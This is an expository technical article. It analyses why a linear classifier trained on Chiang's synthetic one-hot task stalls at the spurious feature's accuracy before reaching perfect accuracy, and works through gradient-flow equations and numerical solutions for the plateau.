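# How a Spurious Feature Delays a Linear Model's Convergence to Perfect Accuracy

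## Background: linear classifiers, gradient descent and spurious features

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds up the products and takes the sign of the sum as its prediction. Theorists still use linear classifiers as a test case because their training is simple enough to work out by hand. But training can stall when one feature agrees with the correct answer on most examples. The classifier can quickly reach the accuracy of that feature alone and then stay there for thousands of steps, even though other weights would classify every input correctly. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) shows such a stall in a small experiment.

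### Margins, the logistic loss and the pull of an example

Let x be the vector of features, w the vector of weights and y the correct label, which is +1 or −1. The model's score is w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d, and its prediction is the sign of the score. The margin of an example is the label times the score, m = y(w·x). The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin but changes no prediction, so the size of a margin is meaningful only relative to the length of w.

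Accuracy is a poor guide for adjusting weights, since it is a count and a small change in w usually leaves it where it was. The usual substitute is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers this average by taking repeated steps against its slope. The slope of the loss in m is −1/(1 + e^m), and m itself changes with w at the rate yx, so a step of size η has the form

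w ← w + η · (average over examples of σ(−m) · yx), where σ(−m) = 1/(1 + e^m).

Each example moves the weights in the direction yx, which increases that example's margin m. The strength of this update, σ(−m), is the example's pull.

| Margin m | Loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) | Pull σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.018 | 0.982 |
| −1 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

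A badly misclassified example at margin m = −4 gets about 55 times as much weight in the gradient as a well-fitted one at m = 4. This weight is always strictly between 0 and 1. For large positive margins it is close to e^(−m), so it falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each further unit of margin.

The formula is the same whichever feature produced the margin, so an example that the model already fits through one feature contributes little to the weights of the others. *Gradient Starvation* (2020), titled after an existing term for this effect, treats it as a leading reason why neural networks neglect useful features. In that paper's introductory example, the favoured feature is enough to fit every training point, so every point ends up contributing little to the gradient. If the favoured feature fails on some examples, those examples still contribute strongly, and the model may not neglect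 the other features.

### Separable data, and what "trapped" can mean

A dataset is linearly separable if some weight vector gives every example a positive margin. On such data the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up any separating vector increases every margin and brings the average loss closer to zero, which it never reaches.

The average loss is also convex in the weights of a single-layer model, because each example's loss has second derivative σ(m)σ(−m) in m, which is always positive, and m is a linear function of w. Any point with zero slope is therefore a global minimum. On separable data the loss has no such point, which Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) show with a short argument in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. Let u be a separating vector. If w moves in the direction u, the average loss changes at the rate −(average of σ(−m) · y(u·x)).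 Both factors are positive for every example, so the rate is negative at every w. Soudry and colleagues conclude that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero from any starting point.

The classifier must then reach perfect accuracy after finitely many steps. A misclassified example has m ≤ 0 and so a loss of at least ln 2. Once the average loss over n examples falls below (ln 2)/n, every example must therefore be classified correctly.

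Chiang describes the stalled models as "trapped" by the spurious feature. For a single-layer model trained this way, "trapped" can only mean slow, and convexity puts no limit on how slow. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) lists the standard properties of the logistic loss: it is convex, its slope never exceeds 1 in size, and its slope changes at a rate of at most 1. Both bounds on the slope are upper limits. A guarantee of fast progress would need a positive lower limit on the curvature, but the curvature, σ(m)σ(−m), shrinks towards zero as the margin m grows in either direction.

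The loss can fall without any gain in accuracy. Suppose a classifier has margin 5 on 96 of 100 examples and margin −1 on the other four. Its average loss is 0.059 and its accuracy is 96%. If further training raises the four negative margins to −0.5, the loss drops to 0.045 but the accuracy is still 96%. A second classifier with margin 0.1 on all 100 examples has perfect accuracy, but its average loss is 0.644, about eleven times the first classifier's initial loss.

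Experiments also show that a higher loss can accompany better accuracy. Tyurin (2024), in *From Logistic Regression to the Perceptron Algorithm*, ran gradient descent on 5,000 images from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The runs with step sizes of 1, 10 and 100 had the highest losses before reaching perfect accuracy, but they reached it soonest. Tyurin calls minimising the loss "a proxy problem" for finding a separator. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and found that between epochs 50 and 4,000 its loss on held-out images rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while its error on them fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The network made fewer mistakes, but its growing weights increased the loss on those that remained.

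### Spurious and robust features

The standard example of a spurious feature is the background in photographs of cows and camels. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reported that recognition systems handled cows on alpine pastures well but missed or misclassified cows on beaches. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) turned this into a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by labelling green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel". The animal's shape is the robust feature, which other authors call "core" or "invariant".

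Definitions of "spurious" differ. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to hold in future as it did in the past. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), a feature is spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Chiang's definition refers only to the data at hand. A spurious feature allows high but imperfect accuracy on its own, while a robust feature determines the label in every case. This last definition is the one that matters for the stall. Most research on shortcuts concerns models that fail when the background changes after training, but the stall occurs without such a change, as errors on the same distribution that supplies the training examples.

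The flip rate, ν, is the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label. These examples, the cows on sand and the camels on grass, form the minority, and the rest form the majority. A model that relies only on the spurious feature has accuracy 1 − ν.

### The four-point dataset

The smallest dataset with both kinds of feature has four points and comes from Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. In most earlier accounts of why models use shortcuts, either the robust feature was too noisy to determine the label, so any accurate model needed the extra information, or the spurious feature was perfectly predictive in training and easier to learn. Nagarajan and colleagues removed both complications in a class of "easy-to-learn" tasks, of which the four-point dataset is the simplest.

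Each example has two features. The robust feature, x_r, equals the label y. The spurious feature, x_s, equals y with probability p = 1 − ν and −y otherwise, where 1/2 ≤ p < 1. (The original version multiplies the spurious feature by a constant, taken here to be 1.) The four possible inputs are a cow or a camel, on grass or on sand. With weights w_r and w_s, every majority example (x_s = y) has margin w_r + w_s, and every minority example (x_s = −y) has margin w_r − w_s. Accuracy is therefore perfect exactly when w_r > |w_s|. The weights (1, 0) meet this condition, so the robust feature alone separates the data.

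Weights that ignore the spurious feature also give the max-margin classifier, which makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a fixed weight length. Equivalently, the max-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. On the four points this requires w_r − |w_s| ≥ 1. Any spurious weight therefore requires w_r to be larger than 1, so the shortest solution is w_r = 1 and w_s = 0. This solution does not depend on the probability p that the spurious feature agrees with the label, provided that all four points occur in the data. Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent nevertheless keeps some spurious weight when it is stopped after a finite time.

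### Where gradient descent ends up, and how slowly

The max-margin classifier matters because gradient descent tends towards it. Soudry and colleagues proved that on linearly separable data, with the logistic loss and a small enough fixed step size, the weights after t steps have the form

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the max-margin vector and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The starting point makes no difference to the limit. The reason lies in the pulls. Late in training all margins are large and each pull is close to e^(−m), so the examples with the smallest margins pull exponentially harder than the rest. These examples, the support vectors, end up supplying almost the whole of each step. The weights therefore grow along a combination of support vectors, and the only direction consistent with this is the max-margin one.

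The logarithm has the same origin, because a pull of about e^(−m) makes the margin m rise at about that rate, and so grow like ln t. The remainder ρ(t) does not vanish, but the main term outgrows it, so the direction of the weights approaches the max-margin direction with an error of order 1/ln t. The loss falls much faster, like 1/t. Halving the error in direction means squaring the number of steps, since ln t is 6.9 after a thousand steps and 13.8 after a million. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, concluded that 1/ln t is the best possible rate at a fixed step size, although more aggressive step sizes can improve on it.

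*Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) proves convergence to the same limit by another route and with explicit conditions. Let γ be the smallest margin that the max-margin classifier achieves with weights of length 1, on n inputs of length at most 1. For a step size of 1, the paper's bound on the direction applies once the number of steps t is large enough that t/(ln t)³ is at least n/γ⁴. For 100 examples and γ = 0.1, that takes roughly 13 billion steps. Convergence may well begin sooner, but the theorem doesn't cover earlier steps. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) raises a similar objection to the asymptotic theory, and proves for the closely related exponential loss that rough alignment with the max-margin direction comes much earlier than the asymptotic rate suggests.

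The optimiser also affects which solution training approaches. Chiang used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) showed that, under suitable conditions, Adam first approaches a different max-margin solution and turns towards the ordinary one only much later. For the first solution, the size of the weight vector is its largest absolute entry instead of its length.

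None of these results determines the time to perfect accuracy. Accuracy is perfect when the weight vector points in a direction that separates the classes, and the set of such directions can be wide. On the four-point dataset, it includes every direction within 45 degrees of the max-margin one. The weights can reach a separating direction long before they get close to their limiting direction, or they can take a long time to reach one.

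A bound on the loss gives a loose upper limit on the number of steps needed to reach perfect accuracy. Ji and Telgarsky proved that with a step size of 1 and weights starting at zero, the average loss on separable data after t steps is at most 1/t + (ln t)²/(2γ²t). For the four-point dataset with p = 0.96 and inputs divided by √2 so that they have length 1, γ = 1/√2 and the bound becomes (1 + (ln t)²)/t. The minority makes up 4% of the data, so accuracy must be perfect once the average loss is below 0.04 · ln 2, or about 0.028. The bound falls below that value after about 2,200 steps.

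Starting from zero weights, gradient descent classifies all four points correctly after one step. Every pull is 1/2 at zero weights, so the first step moves w_r and w_s in the proportion 1 to 2p − 1. Since 2p − 1 is less than 1, w_r is then larger than w_s, and all four points are on the correct side. Each later step raises both the majority and minority margins, so no errors return. The four-point dataset therefore has no plateau when training starts from zero, even though its weights need the usual logarithmic time to settle. By contrast, single-layer models took thousands of steps to reach perfect accuracy on Chiang's data, which is also linearly separable.

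## The experiment that showed the delay

Chiang designed the experiment as a first step towards a claim about language models. In masked language modelling, a model learns to fill in hidden words before it learns its actual task. Chiang argued that this earlier training makes the model depend less on individual words that correlate with the label. In a hate-speech dataset, for instance, words such as "woman" or "black" may appear mostly in hateful posts, although they don't make a post hateful. The presence of such a word is a spurious feature with very few possible values, while the context that determines whether a post is hateful has a great many. The toy task keeps this imbalance by pairing a two-valued spurious feature with a robust feature that has d values.

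The four-point dataset of Nagarajan and colleagues has no such imbalance. Its robust feature is a single number, so the model uses the same weight for that feature in every example, whereas Chiang's task requires a separate weight for each value of the robust feature.

### The task

Each example starts with a whole number i drawn uniformly at random from 1 to d. The robust feature is a one-hot vector, a list of d numbers with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else. The label is +1 if i is odd and −1 if i is even.

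The spurious feature is a one-hot vector of length two, where (0, 1) indicates the label +1 and (1, 0) indicates the label −1. On most coordinates of the robust feature, called the matched coordinates, it always agrees with the label. On a block of 2νd coordinates in the middle of the range, called the mixed coordinates, a fair coin determines its value. The mixed coordinates account for a fraction 2ν of all examples, and the spurious feature disagrees with the label in half of those, so the flip rate over the whole dataset is ν.

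With d = 10 and ν = 0.1, the block holds two coordinates, 5 and 6. The complete dataset is then:

| Coordinate i | Label | Spurious feature | Share of examples | Spurious feature is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 7, 9 | +1 | (0, 1) | 10% each | right |
| 2, 4, 8, 10 | −1 | (1, 0) | 10% each | right |
| 5 | +1 | (0, 1) | 5% | right |
| 5 | +1 | (1, 0) | 5% | wrong |
| 6 | −1 | (1, 0) | 5% | right |
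| 6 | −1 | (0, 1) | 5% | wrong |

The model's input is the two vectors joined end to end. For i = 3 the input is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), with the spurious feature in the first two places. Each input has only two nonzero entries, so the score is the sum of two weights, one for the spurious value and one for the coordinate. Every example has a margin of 1 when the weights are +1 on every odd coordinate, −1 on every even coordinate and 0 on the spurious feature. The data are therefore linearly separable for every d and ν.

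The minority examples all lie on the mixed coordinates, whereas in the four-point dataset the spurious feature can fail on any example. A stronger correlation here means fewer mixed coordinates. Each mixed coordinate comes up in 1/d of the examples and the coin is wrong in half of those, so each minority input has probability 1/(2d), whatever the flip rate. At d = 50, lowering the flip rate ν from 0.10 to 0.04 cuts the number of mixed coordinates from ten to four, but each remaining minority input still makes up 1% of the data. If training takes longer at the lower flip rate, the reason can't be that individual minority inputs have become rarer.

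### Training and the stopping rule

Chiang trained single-layer linear models on this task using Adam with a learning rate of 0.001 and the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss. Every training step used a fresh random batch from the process above, so the model had no fixed training set to memorise, and the training data had the same distribution as the data that defined accuracy.

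Chiang could also measure accuracy exactly, because there are only d(1 + 2ν) distinct inputs, which is 54 for d = 50 and ν = 0.04, and 1,000 for d = 500 and ν = 0.50. Every 25 steps, Chiang checked whether the weights classified every input correctly, and declared a model converged after five perfect checks in a row. Chiang required five because the next random batch can push a weight back across the boundary after a single perfect check.

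The reported step counts seem to leave out this confirmation period. Five checks span at least 100 steps, but one of the three-layer networks in the same experiment averaged 89 steps. The count must therefore stop before the fifth check, presumably at the first perfect check of the five.

### The results

The table gives the average number of steps to perfect accuracy over 25 random seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

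| d | ν = 0.04 | ν = 0.10 | ν = 0.25 | ν = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,680 (189.5) | 2,664 (121.2) | 1,420 (96.0) | 306 (79.8) |
| 100 | 5,466 (170.1) | 3,789 (99.2) | 1,952 (64.9) | 330 (78.0) |
| 500 | 11,127 (265.9) | 7,912 (169.2) | 4,321 (152.3) | 576 (150.0) |

The last column, ν = 0.50, is the control, where every coordinate is mixed and the spurious feature carries no information about the label. With a flip rate of 0.04, training took 12 times as long as the control at d = 50 and 19 times as long at d = 500. Training time rose with every increase in the correlation or in d.

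Chance does not explain these differences. In the nine settings with a correlation, the standard deviation is between 2% and 7% of the mean, and neighbouring settings differ by more than five standard deviations. The control runs vary more, by about a quarter of their mean, so the gap between 306 and 330 steps could be due to chance.

Even the control, ν = 0.50, takes longer than the task requires. If all weights started at zero and each step used the average gradient over the whole distribution, the first step would move every coordinate's weight towards its own label and leave the spurious weights at zero. Accuracy would then be perfect after one step. The control's 306 steps at d = 50 must come from nonzero starting weights, random batches, or both.

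For flip rates below 0.5, Chiang reports that the models tended to get stuck at accuracy 1 − ν "for iterations". This is the only evidence of a plateau in the single-layer models, because Chiang plotted accuracy during training only for two-layer networks. The table gives the time to perfect accuracy, which is only an upper limit on how long the plateau lasted. At d = 500 and ν = 0.04, for example, there are 40 mixed coordinates, and an error on one of them lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. A model could leave the plateau early, climb to 99.9% and then take a long time to get the last coordinate right.

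Nagarajan and colleagues had already found that stronger correlations slow training under plain gradient descent, but they measured how fast the spurious weight fades rather than accuracy.

### The width of the middle block

The 2021 paper gives two conflicting definitions of the middle block, so anyone rebuilding the task has to choose one. The text places the block between d/2 − νd and d/2 + νd, which makes it 2νd coordinates wide. The printed equation makes the spurious feature random only where i is within νd/2 of the centre, which makes the block half as wide.

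Only the wider block, with a share 2ν of the coordinates, fits the rest of the paper. If a share b of the coordinates is mixed, the spurious feature is right in 1 − b/2 of the examples. A share of 2ν therefore gives the stated accuracy of 1 − ν, while a share of ν gives 1 − ν/2. With the narrower block, the plateau at ν = 0.04 would be at 98% instead of 96%. At ν = 0.50 the spurious feature would still be right 75% of the time, so the last column would no longer be a control. The sharp fall in training time between ν = 0.25 and ν = 0.50, from 4,321 steps to 576 at d = 500, also makes more sense if the correlation has disappeared at ν = 0.50.

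The same equation also mistakenly sets the spurious feature equal to the robust one on the matched coordinates, even though one vector has two entries and the other has d.

*On a Benefit of Masked Language Model Pretraining* (Chiang, 2023), the conference version of the paper, corrected both points. The block now has 2νd coordinates, and a separate function turns the coordinate into the matching two-entry vector. A later passage on the models' weights still describes the middle part as νd coordinates wide, as in the 2021 version. The block also has a small rounding problem. If it includes both printed endpoints, it runs from 23 to 27 at d = 50 and ν = 0.04, which makes five coordinates instead of four and lowers the spurious feature's accuracy to 95%.

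The 2023 version also replaced the odd–even labelling rule with one that labels coordinates in the first half of the range −1 and the rest +1. Yet all twelve single-layer results are the same as before, including the standard deviations. This need not be an error, because a linear model on one-hot inputs does not use the order of the coordinates. Under either rule, half of the matched coordinates and half of the mixed ones have each label, apart from rounding at the edges, so renumbering the coordinates turns one version of the task into the other.

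### What the optimiser and the missing settings change

The background theory on separable data mostly concerns plain gradient descent, in which the step for each weight is proportional to its gradient. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) instead keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate to get the step. If a weight's gradient is steady, the ratio is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about the learning rate whether the gradient is large or small. Multiplying all gradients by a positive constant doesn't change the steps.

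At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight needs roughly a thousand steps to move by one unit. It can move about 3.7 units in 3,680 steps and about 0.3 in 306. Chiang's results run to "thousands of steps" partly because of this learning rate, which is the default that Kingma and Ba recommend. A learning rate ten times as large would probably cut the counts by a factor close to ten, so the ratios between the counts are more informative than the counts themselves.

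Adam matters even more for the comparison across dimensions. When d rises from 50 to 500, each coordinate appears in a tenth as many examples, so its average gradient shrinks accordingly. Plain gradient descent shrinks its updates by the same factor, while Adam's rescaling cancels at least part of the reduction. Kingma and Ba saw this benefit in practice when they trained a logistic regression on film reviews, each coded by which of 10,000 common words it contained. Most words are absent from most reviews, and Adam reduced the loss considerably faster than gradient descent with momentum.

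The size of the effect depends on the data. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies a linear model that predicts the next word from a one-hot code of the current one. It assumes that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, which is roughly true of real text. Under this assumption, the number of steps gradient descent needs to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size. For sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam that moves every weight by the same amount, the number grows only with the square root of the vocabulary size. These exponents don't carry over to Chiang's task, where all coordinates are equally common and the loss is different, but they are a good reason not to attribute the growth down the columns of Chiang's table to the data alone.

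Neither version of Chiang's paper gives the batch size or the starting weights for these models. The implementation details in the 2023 appendix cover only the language experiments. The batch size determines how unevenly the coordinates receive their updates. At d = 500, a given coordinate appears on average in about 6% of batches if each batch holds 32 examples, and in 86% if each holds 1,000.

The results do rule out the smallest batches. The control took 576 steps on average. With one example per step, about 500 × 0.998⁵⁷⁶ ≈ 158 of the 500 coordinates would not have appeared by then. Their weights would be unchanged, and the model could hardly have classified all of them correctly by luck.

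It is also unclear whether the models had one output or two. With two outputs, one for each class, the score is their difference. Adam then moves two weights in opposite directions at every step, so the score can change twice as fast, which alone could change the counts by a factor of about two.

### Whether the extra dimensions are irrelevant

The added dimensions are all part of the robust feature, not irrelevant inputs. Each coordinate determines the label for 1/d of the examples and is zero for the rest. When d rises from 50 to 500, the robust feature is still perfectly predictive, but it is now split across 500 coordinates, each of which is nonzero in 0.2% of the examples instead of 2%. Chiang suggests that training takes longer because this learning signal is sparser.

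Truly irrelevant inputs would behave differently. If an extra input were zero in every example, the gradient for its weight would be zero at every step, so the weight would never change and the training time would stay the same. Random noise inputs could slow training, but Chiang did not test any. The table therefore gives no evidence about how inputs that are irrelevant in the usual sense affect training time.

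The model also cannot generalise from one coordinate to another. An update for coordinate 7 leaves the weight of coordinate 9 unchanged, even though both are odd and have the same label. This makes the task unlike language, where similar contexts share words and what a model learns from one sentence carries over to others.

However, the model can reach perfect accuracy without learning a weight for many of the coordinates. On a matched coordinate the spurious feature is always right, so the coordinate's own weight can stay at zero as long as the spurious weights give a positive margin. At d = 50 and ν = 0.04, 46 of the 50 coordinates are matched. Perfect accuracy then depends on the other four, where the robust weight has to outweigh the spurious one whenever the coin flip makes the spurious feature wrong.

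## How the plateau forms and ends

Chiang reported the stall without deriving it. It can be calculated directly because the task is simple enough that, under plain gradient descent, three numbers describe the whole model at any moment. The calculation uses gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to the negative gradient of the loss, averaged over the examples. One unit of time corresponds to one step at a learning rate of 1, or a thousand steps at a learning rate of 0.001.

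### Three weights and their equations

Suppose all weights start at zero. The matched coordinates are equally common and the spurious feature is right on all of them, so their weights stay equal in size throughout training. The same holds for the mixed coordinates among themselves. The two labels mirror each other, so it is enough to record each weight with a sign that makes it positive when it helps:

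- a is the spurious weight, which adds to the margin when the spurious feature is right and subtracts from it when the feature is wrong;
- bₘ is the weight on a matched coordinate;
- bₓ is the weight on a mixed coordinate.

There are then only three kinds of example.

| Kind of example | Share of the data | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Matched coordinate | 1 − 2ν | bₘ + a |
| Mixed coordinate, spurious feature right | ν | bₓ + a |
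| Mixed coordinate, spurious feature wrong (the minority) | ν | bₓ − a |

An example with margin m pulls with strength σ(−m) on every weight it uses. All examples use the spurious weight. The first two kinds push it up and the minority pushes it down, so

a′ = (1 − 2ν)σ(−(bₘ + a)) + νσ(−(bₓ + a)) − νσ(a − bₓ),

where the prime stands for the rate of change. Only the examples on a given coordinate affect that coordinate's weight, and these make up 1/d of the data. On a mixed coordinate they divide equally between the second and third kinds, and both push the weight up:

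bₘ′ = (1/d)σ(−(bₘ + a))

bₓ′ = (1/(2d))[σ(−(bₓ + a)) + σ(a − bₓ)]

In these equations, the spurious feature is a single input of +1 or −1. Chiang coded it as two entries, each nonzero in half of the examples, which would halve the speed at which a moves. This does not change where a settles, and when d is large it does not change the length of the plateau either, because a settles long before the robust weights have grown much.

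As long as a is positive, the model classifies the first two kinds of example correctly. Accuracy is therefore perfect when bₓ > a and equal to 1 − ν when bₓ < a.

### The spurious weight runs ahead

At zero weights, every pull is 1/2. The upward and downward pushes on the spurious weight a cancel on the mixed coordinates, which leaves a′ = (1 − 2ν)/2. Both kinds of robust weight initially grow at rate 1/(2d). With ν = 0.04 and d = 50, a initially grows by 0.46 per unit of time and each robust weight by 0.01.

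The ratio between these speeds is 46 because there are 46 matched coordinates. Each coordinate's examples push equally hard on their own weight and on the spurious weight, so the spurious weight receives all 46 pushes at once. The minority examples are misclassified as soon as training begins, since a has already overtaken bₓ. Something similar happens in at least one nonlinear model. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that the spurious feature outgrows all others early in the training of a two-layer network.

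While the robust weights are still close to zero, the first equation reduces to

a′ = (1 − ν)σ(−a) − νσ(a) = σ(−a) − ν,

because σ(a) = 1 − σ(−a). This equation has an exact solution. Starting from zero, the spurious weight reaches the value a at time

t = (1/(1 − ν)) · [a + (1/ν) ln((1 − 2ν)/(1 − ν − νeᵃ))].

For ν = 0.04, the formula gives 3.1 units of time for a = 1, 10.6 for a = 2 and 49 for a = 3. The rise slows sharply because the model fits the majority increasingly well, which weakens the upward push. The downward push from the minority grows at the same time because those examples move further onto the wrong side.

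### The balance at the log-odds

The rise stops where σ(−a) = ν, which gives

a = ln((1 − ν)/ν).

This is the log-odds of the spurious feature, and for ν = 0.04 it is ln 24, or 3.18. At this point each majority example pulls with strength 0.04 and each minority example with strength 0.96. There are 24 times as many majority examples, so the total pulls of the two groups cancel.

A logistic model converts a score of a in favour of a label into a predicted probability of σ(a). At the balance point σ(a) = 1 − ν, so the model assigns a probability of 96% to the label that the spurious feature indicates, which matches how often that label is correct. This weight would be the best one if the spurious feature were the only input, so the gradient does not change a until the robust weights start to matter.

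The minority examples hold the spurious weight at a finite value. If the flip rate were exactly zero, the equation would be a′ = σ(−a), and the weight would keep growing forever, but ever more slowly.

The position of the balance depends on the loss. Nagarajan and colleagues used the exponential loss, e^(−m), in part of their analysis and found that the gradient of the spurious weight vanishes at ½ ln((1 − ν)/ν), which is half the log-odds, or 1.59 for ν = 0.04. Under this loss, the pull of a misclassified example is not capped at 1, so the same minority stops the spurious weight at a smaller value. In Chiang's task, the mixed weights would then have half as far to go, and each would start about five times as fast, moving at about 2.55/d at the balance point compared with 0.5/d under the logistic loss.

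Near the balance point, the remaining gap closes at the rate ν(1 − ν). When ν = 0.04, it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 26 units of time, while a mixed weight gains at most 0.26 over the same period at d = 50. The spurious weight therefore settles well before any mixed weight can grow to a comparable size. At smaller d or smaller ν, the two speeds are less clearly separated.

### The mixed coordinates catch up

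When a is at the log-odds and bₓ is near zero, the two pulls on a mixed coordinate are ν and 1 − ν. They add up to 1, so bₓ grows at 1/(2d), or 0.01 per unit of time at d = 50. A matched coordinate has only well-fitted examples, so its weight grows at ν/d, or 0.0008, which is 12.5 times slower.

The spurious feature delays perfect accuracy because the mixed weights have further to go. Without the feature, any positive mixed weight would be enough, but with it the weight has to exceed 3. The feature does not slow the mixed weights down. Their initial speed is 1/(2d) with or without it, because when the spurious weight is large, the examples on which the feature is right contribute almost nothing, while those on which it is wrong contribute almost twice as much as they would without it. Later, the spurious weight speeds the mixed weights up. At bₓ = 2, their speed is 0.39/d with a near 3.2,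 compared with 0.12/d without a spurious feature.

Only the matched coordinates lose their gradient as *Gradient Starvation* describes, and the model does not need them. Averaged over the whole dataset, the gradient on the robust weights falls from 1/2 at the start to 2ν(1 − ν) at the balance point. This is 4ν(1 − ν) of its starting value, or 15% for ν = 0.04. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives a factor of the same form for neural networks in which one part has already learned the spurious feature. The gradient on the remaining part's core weights shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) of its former size, where λ is the strength of the correlation. In the one-hot task the slowdown is very uneven, with the matched coordinates dropping to 8% of their starting speed and the mixed ones not slowing at all.

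The plateau lasts at least 2d × 3.18, or about 6.4d, units of time, because bₓ must reach the log-odds of 3.18 and never grows faster than 1/(2d). At d = 50, that is 318 units. Two effects make the plateau longer. As bₓ rises, the margin of the minority examples rises from −3.18 to zero and their pull falls from 0.96 to 0.5, so the mixed weights grow at about half speed near the end. The weaker minority pull also upsets the balance on the spurious weight, which starts to rise again.

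For large d, the size of both effects can be found by assuming that a always sits exactly at its current balance point, where a′ = 0:

(1 − 2ν)σ(−(bₘ + a)) = ν[σ(a − bₓ) − σ(−(bₓ + a))].

This condition determines a for any given bₘ and bₓ. The other two equations both contain the factor 1/d, so if time is measured in multiples of d, the problem no longer depends on d. In a numerical solution for ν = 0.04, bₓ overtakes a at a time of about 9.25d, when both are 3.51 and the matched weights have reached only 0.30. For d = 50, that time is roughly 460 units.

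Solving all three equations numerically at d = 50, without the large-d assumption, gives a crossing after about 447 units, with a at 3.39. The crossing comes slightly earlier than under that assumption because the matched weights grow faster in the opening phase, while a is small and their examples still produce large gradients. The matched weights then contribute a little to the majority's margin, which slightly lowers the spurious weight's balance point. The spurious weight also stays a few hundredths below its balance point while that point is rising.

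At the crossing, bₓ is growing about four times as fast as a, so the minority margins pass straight through zero and accuracy rises from 96% to 100%. In this idealised model, the four mixed coordinates cross at the same time. With random starting weights and batches, they would cross one after another, each adding one percentage point to accuracy.

### The loss falls throughout

The table follows the numerical solution for ν = 0.04 and d = 50.

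| Time | a | bₘ | bₓ | Minority margin | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.93 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −1.83 | 96% | 0.204 |
| 50 | 2.94 | 0.10 | 0.49 | −2.45 | 96% | 0.146 |
| 100 | 3.07 | 0.14 | 0.95 | −2.12 | 96% | 0.126 |
| 200 | 3.12 | 0.21 | 1.81 | −1.31 | 96% | 0.095 |
| 300 | 3.20 | 0.28 | 2.54 | −0.67 | 96% | 0.071 |
| 400 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 3.14 | −0.19 | 96% | 0.055 |
| 450 | 3.39 | 0.36 | 3.40 | 0.01 | 100% | 0.049 |

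The loss starts at ln 2, or 0.693, and falls the whole time. The minority margins reach their lowest point, about −2.46, after roughly 40 units. They then climb steadily for the remaining 400 units of the plateau.

A model that used only the spurious feature could never get its loss below −(0.96 ln 0.96 + 0.04 ln 0.04), which is 0.168. The full model's loss falls below this value after about 20 units, but at that point its accuracy is still no higher than that of a model using only the spurious feature.

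That the loss must fall can also be read off the equations. Under gradient flow, the loss decreases at a rate equal to the sum of the squared speeds of all the weights. Here there is one spurious weight, (1 − 2ν)d matched weights and 2νd mixed weights, so

rate of decrease = (a′)² + (1 − 2ν)d · (bₘ′)² + 2νd · (bₓ′)².

The robust weights never stop growing, so this rate is always positive, but it becomes very small. At the start it is 0.217 per unit of time, almost all from the spurious weight. After 100 units it is 0.00036, about 600 times smaller, and the four mixed coordinates account for 92% of it. On a plot of the loss that includes the opening drop, this part of the curve could easily look flat. Someone who stopped training when the loss seemed to level off would probably stop on the plateau.

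### When a plateau occurs at all

The four-point dataset has no plateau when training starts from zero, but changing the robust feature from y to γy, where γ is a small positive constant, produces one. The robust feature still determines the label in every example, but its magnitude is smaller.

Let r be the robust feature's contribution to the margin, which is γ times its weight. The factor γ enters twice, once because the gradient of the weight is proportional to the feature and once because the weight's effect on the margin is. With p = 1 − ν, the equations are

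r′ = γ²[pσ(−(r + a)) + νσ(a − r)]

a′ = pσ(−(r + a)) − νσ(a − r).

At zero weights, r grows at rate γ²/2 and a at rate (2p − 1)/2. The rate for a reflects the first update, which Nagarajan and colleagues identify as the step in which gradient descent "absorbs" the spurious correlation. The minority margin is r − a, so it immediately turns negative if γ² < 2p − 1.

If γ² is at least 2p − 1, the minority margin never turns negative. For γ ≥ 1 this is clear, since r then grows faster than a at every moment. For smaller γ, suppose the minority margin were to return to zero at some later time. The minority pull would then be exactly 1/2, while the majority pull would be below 1/2, because the majority margin r + a is positive by then. The minority margin would be changing at the rate

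r′ − a′ = (1 + γ²)ν/2 − (1 − γ²)pσ(−(r + a)) > ½[γ² − (2p − 1)] ≥ 0.

It would be rising, so it cannot cross zero from above. The model therefore misclassifies the minority at some point if and only if γ² is less than 2p − 1.

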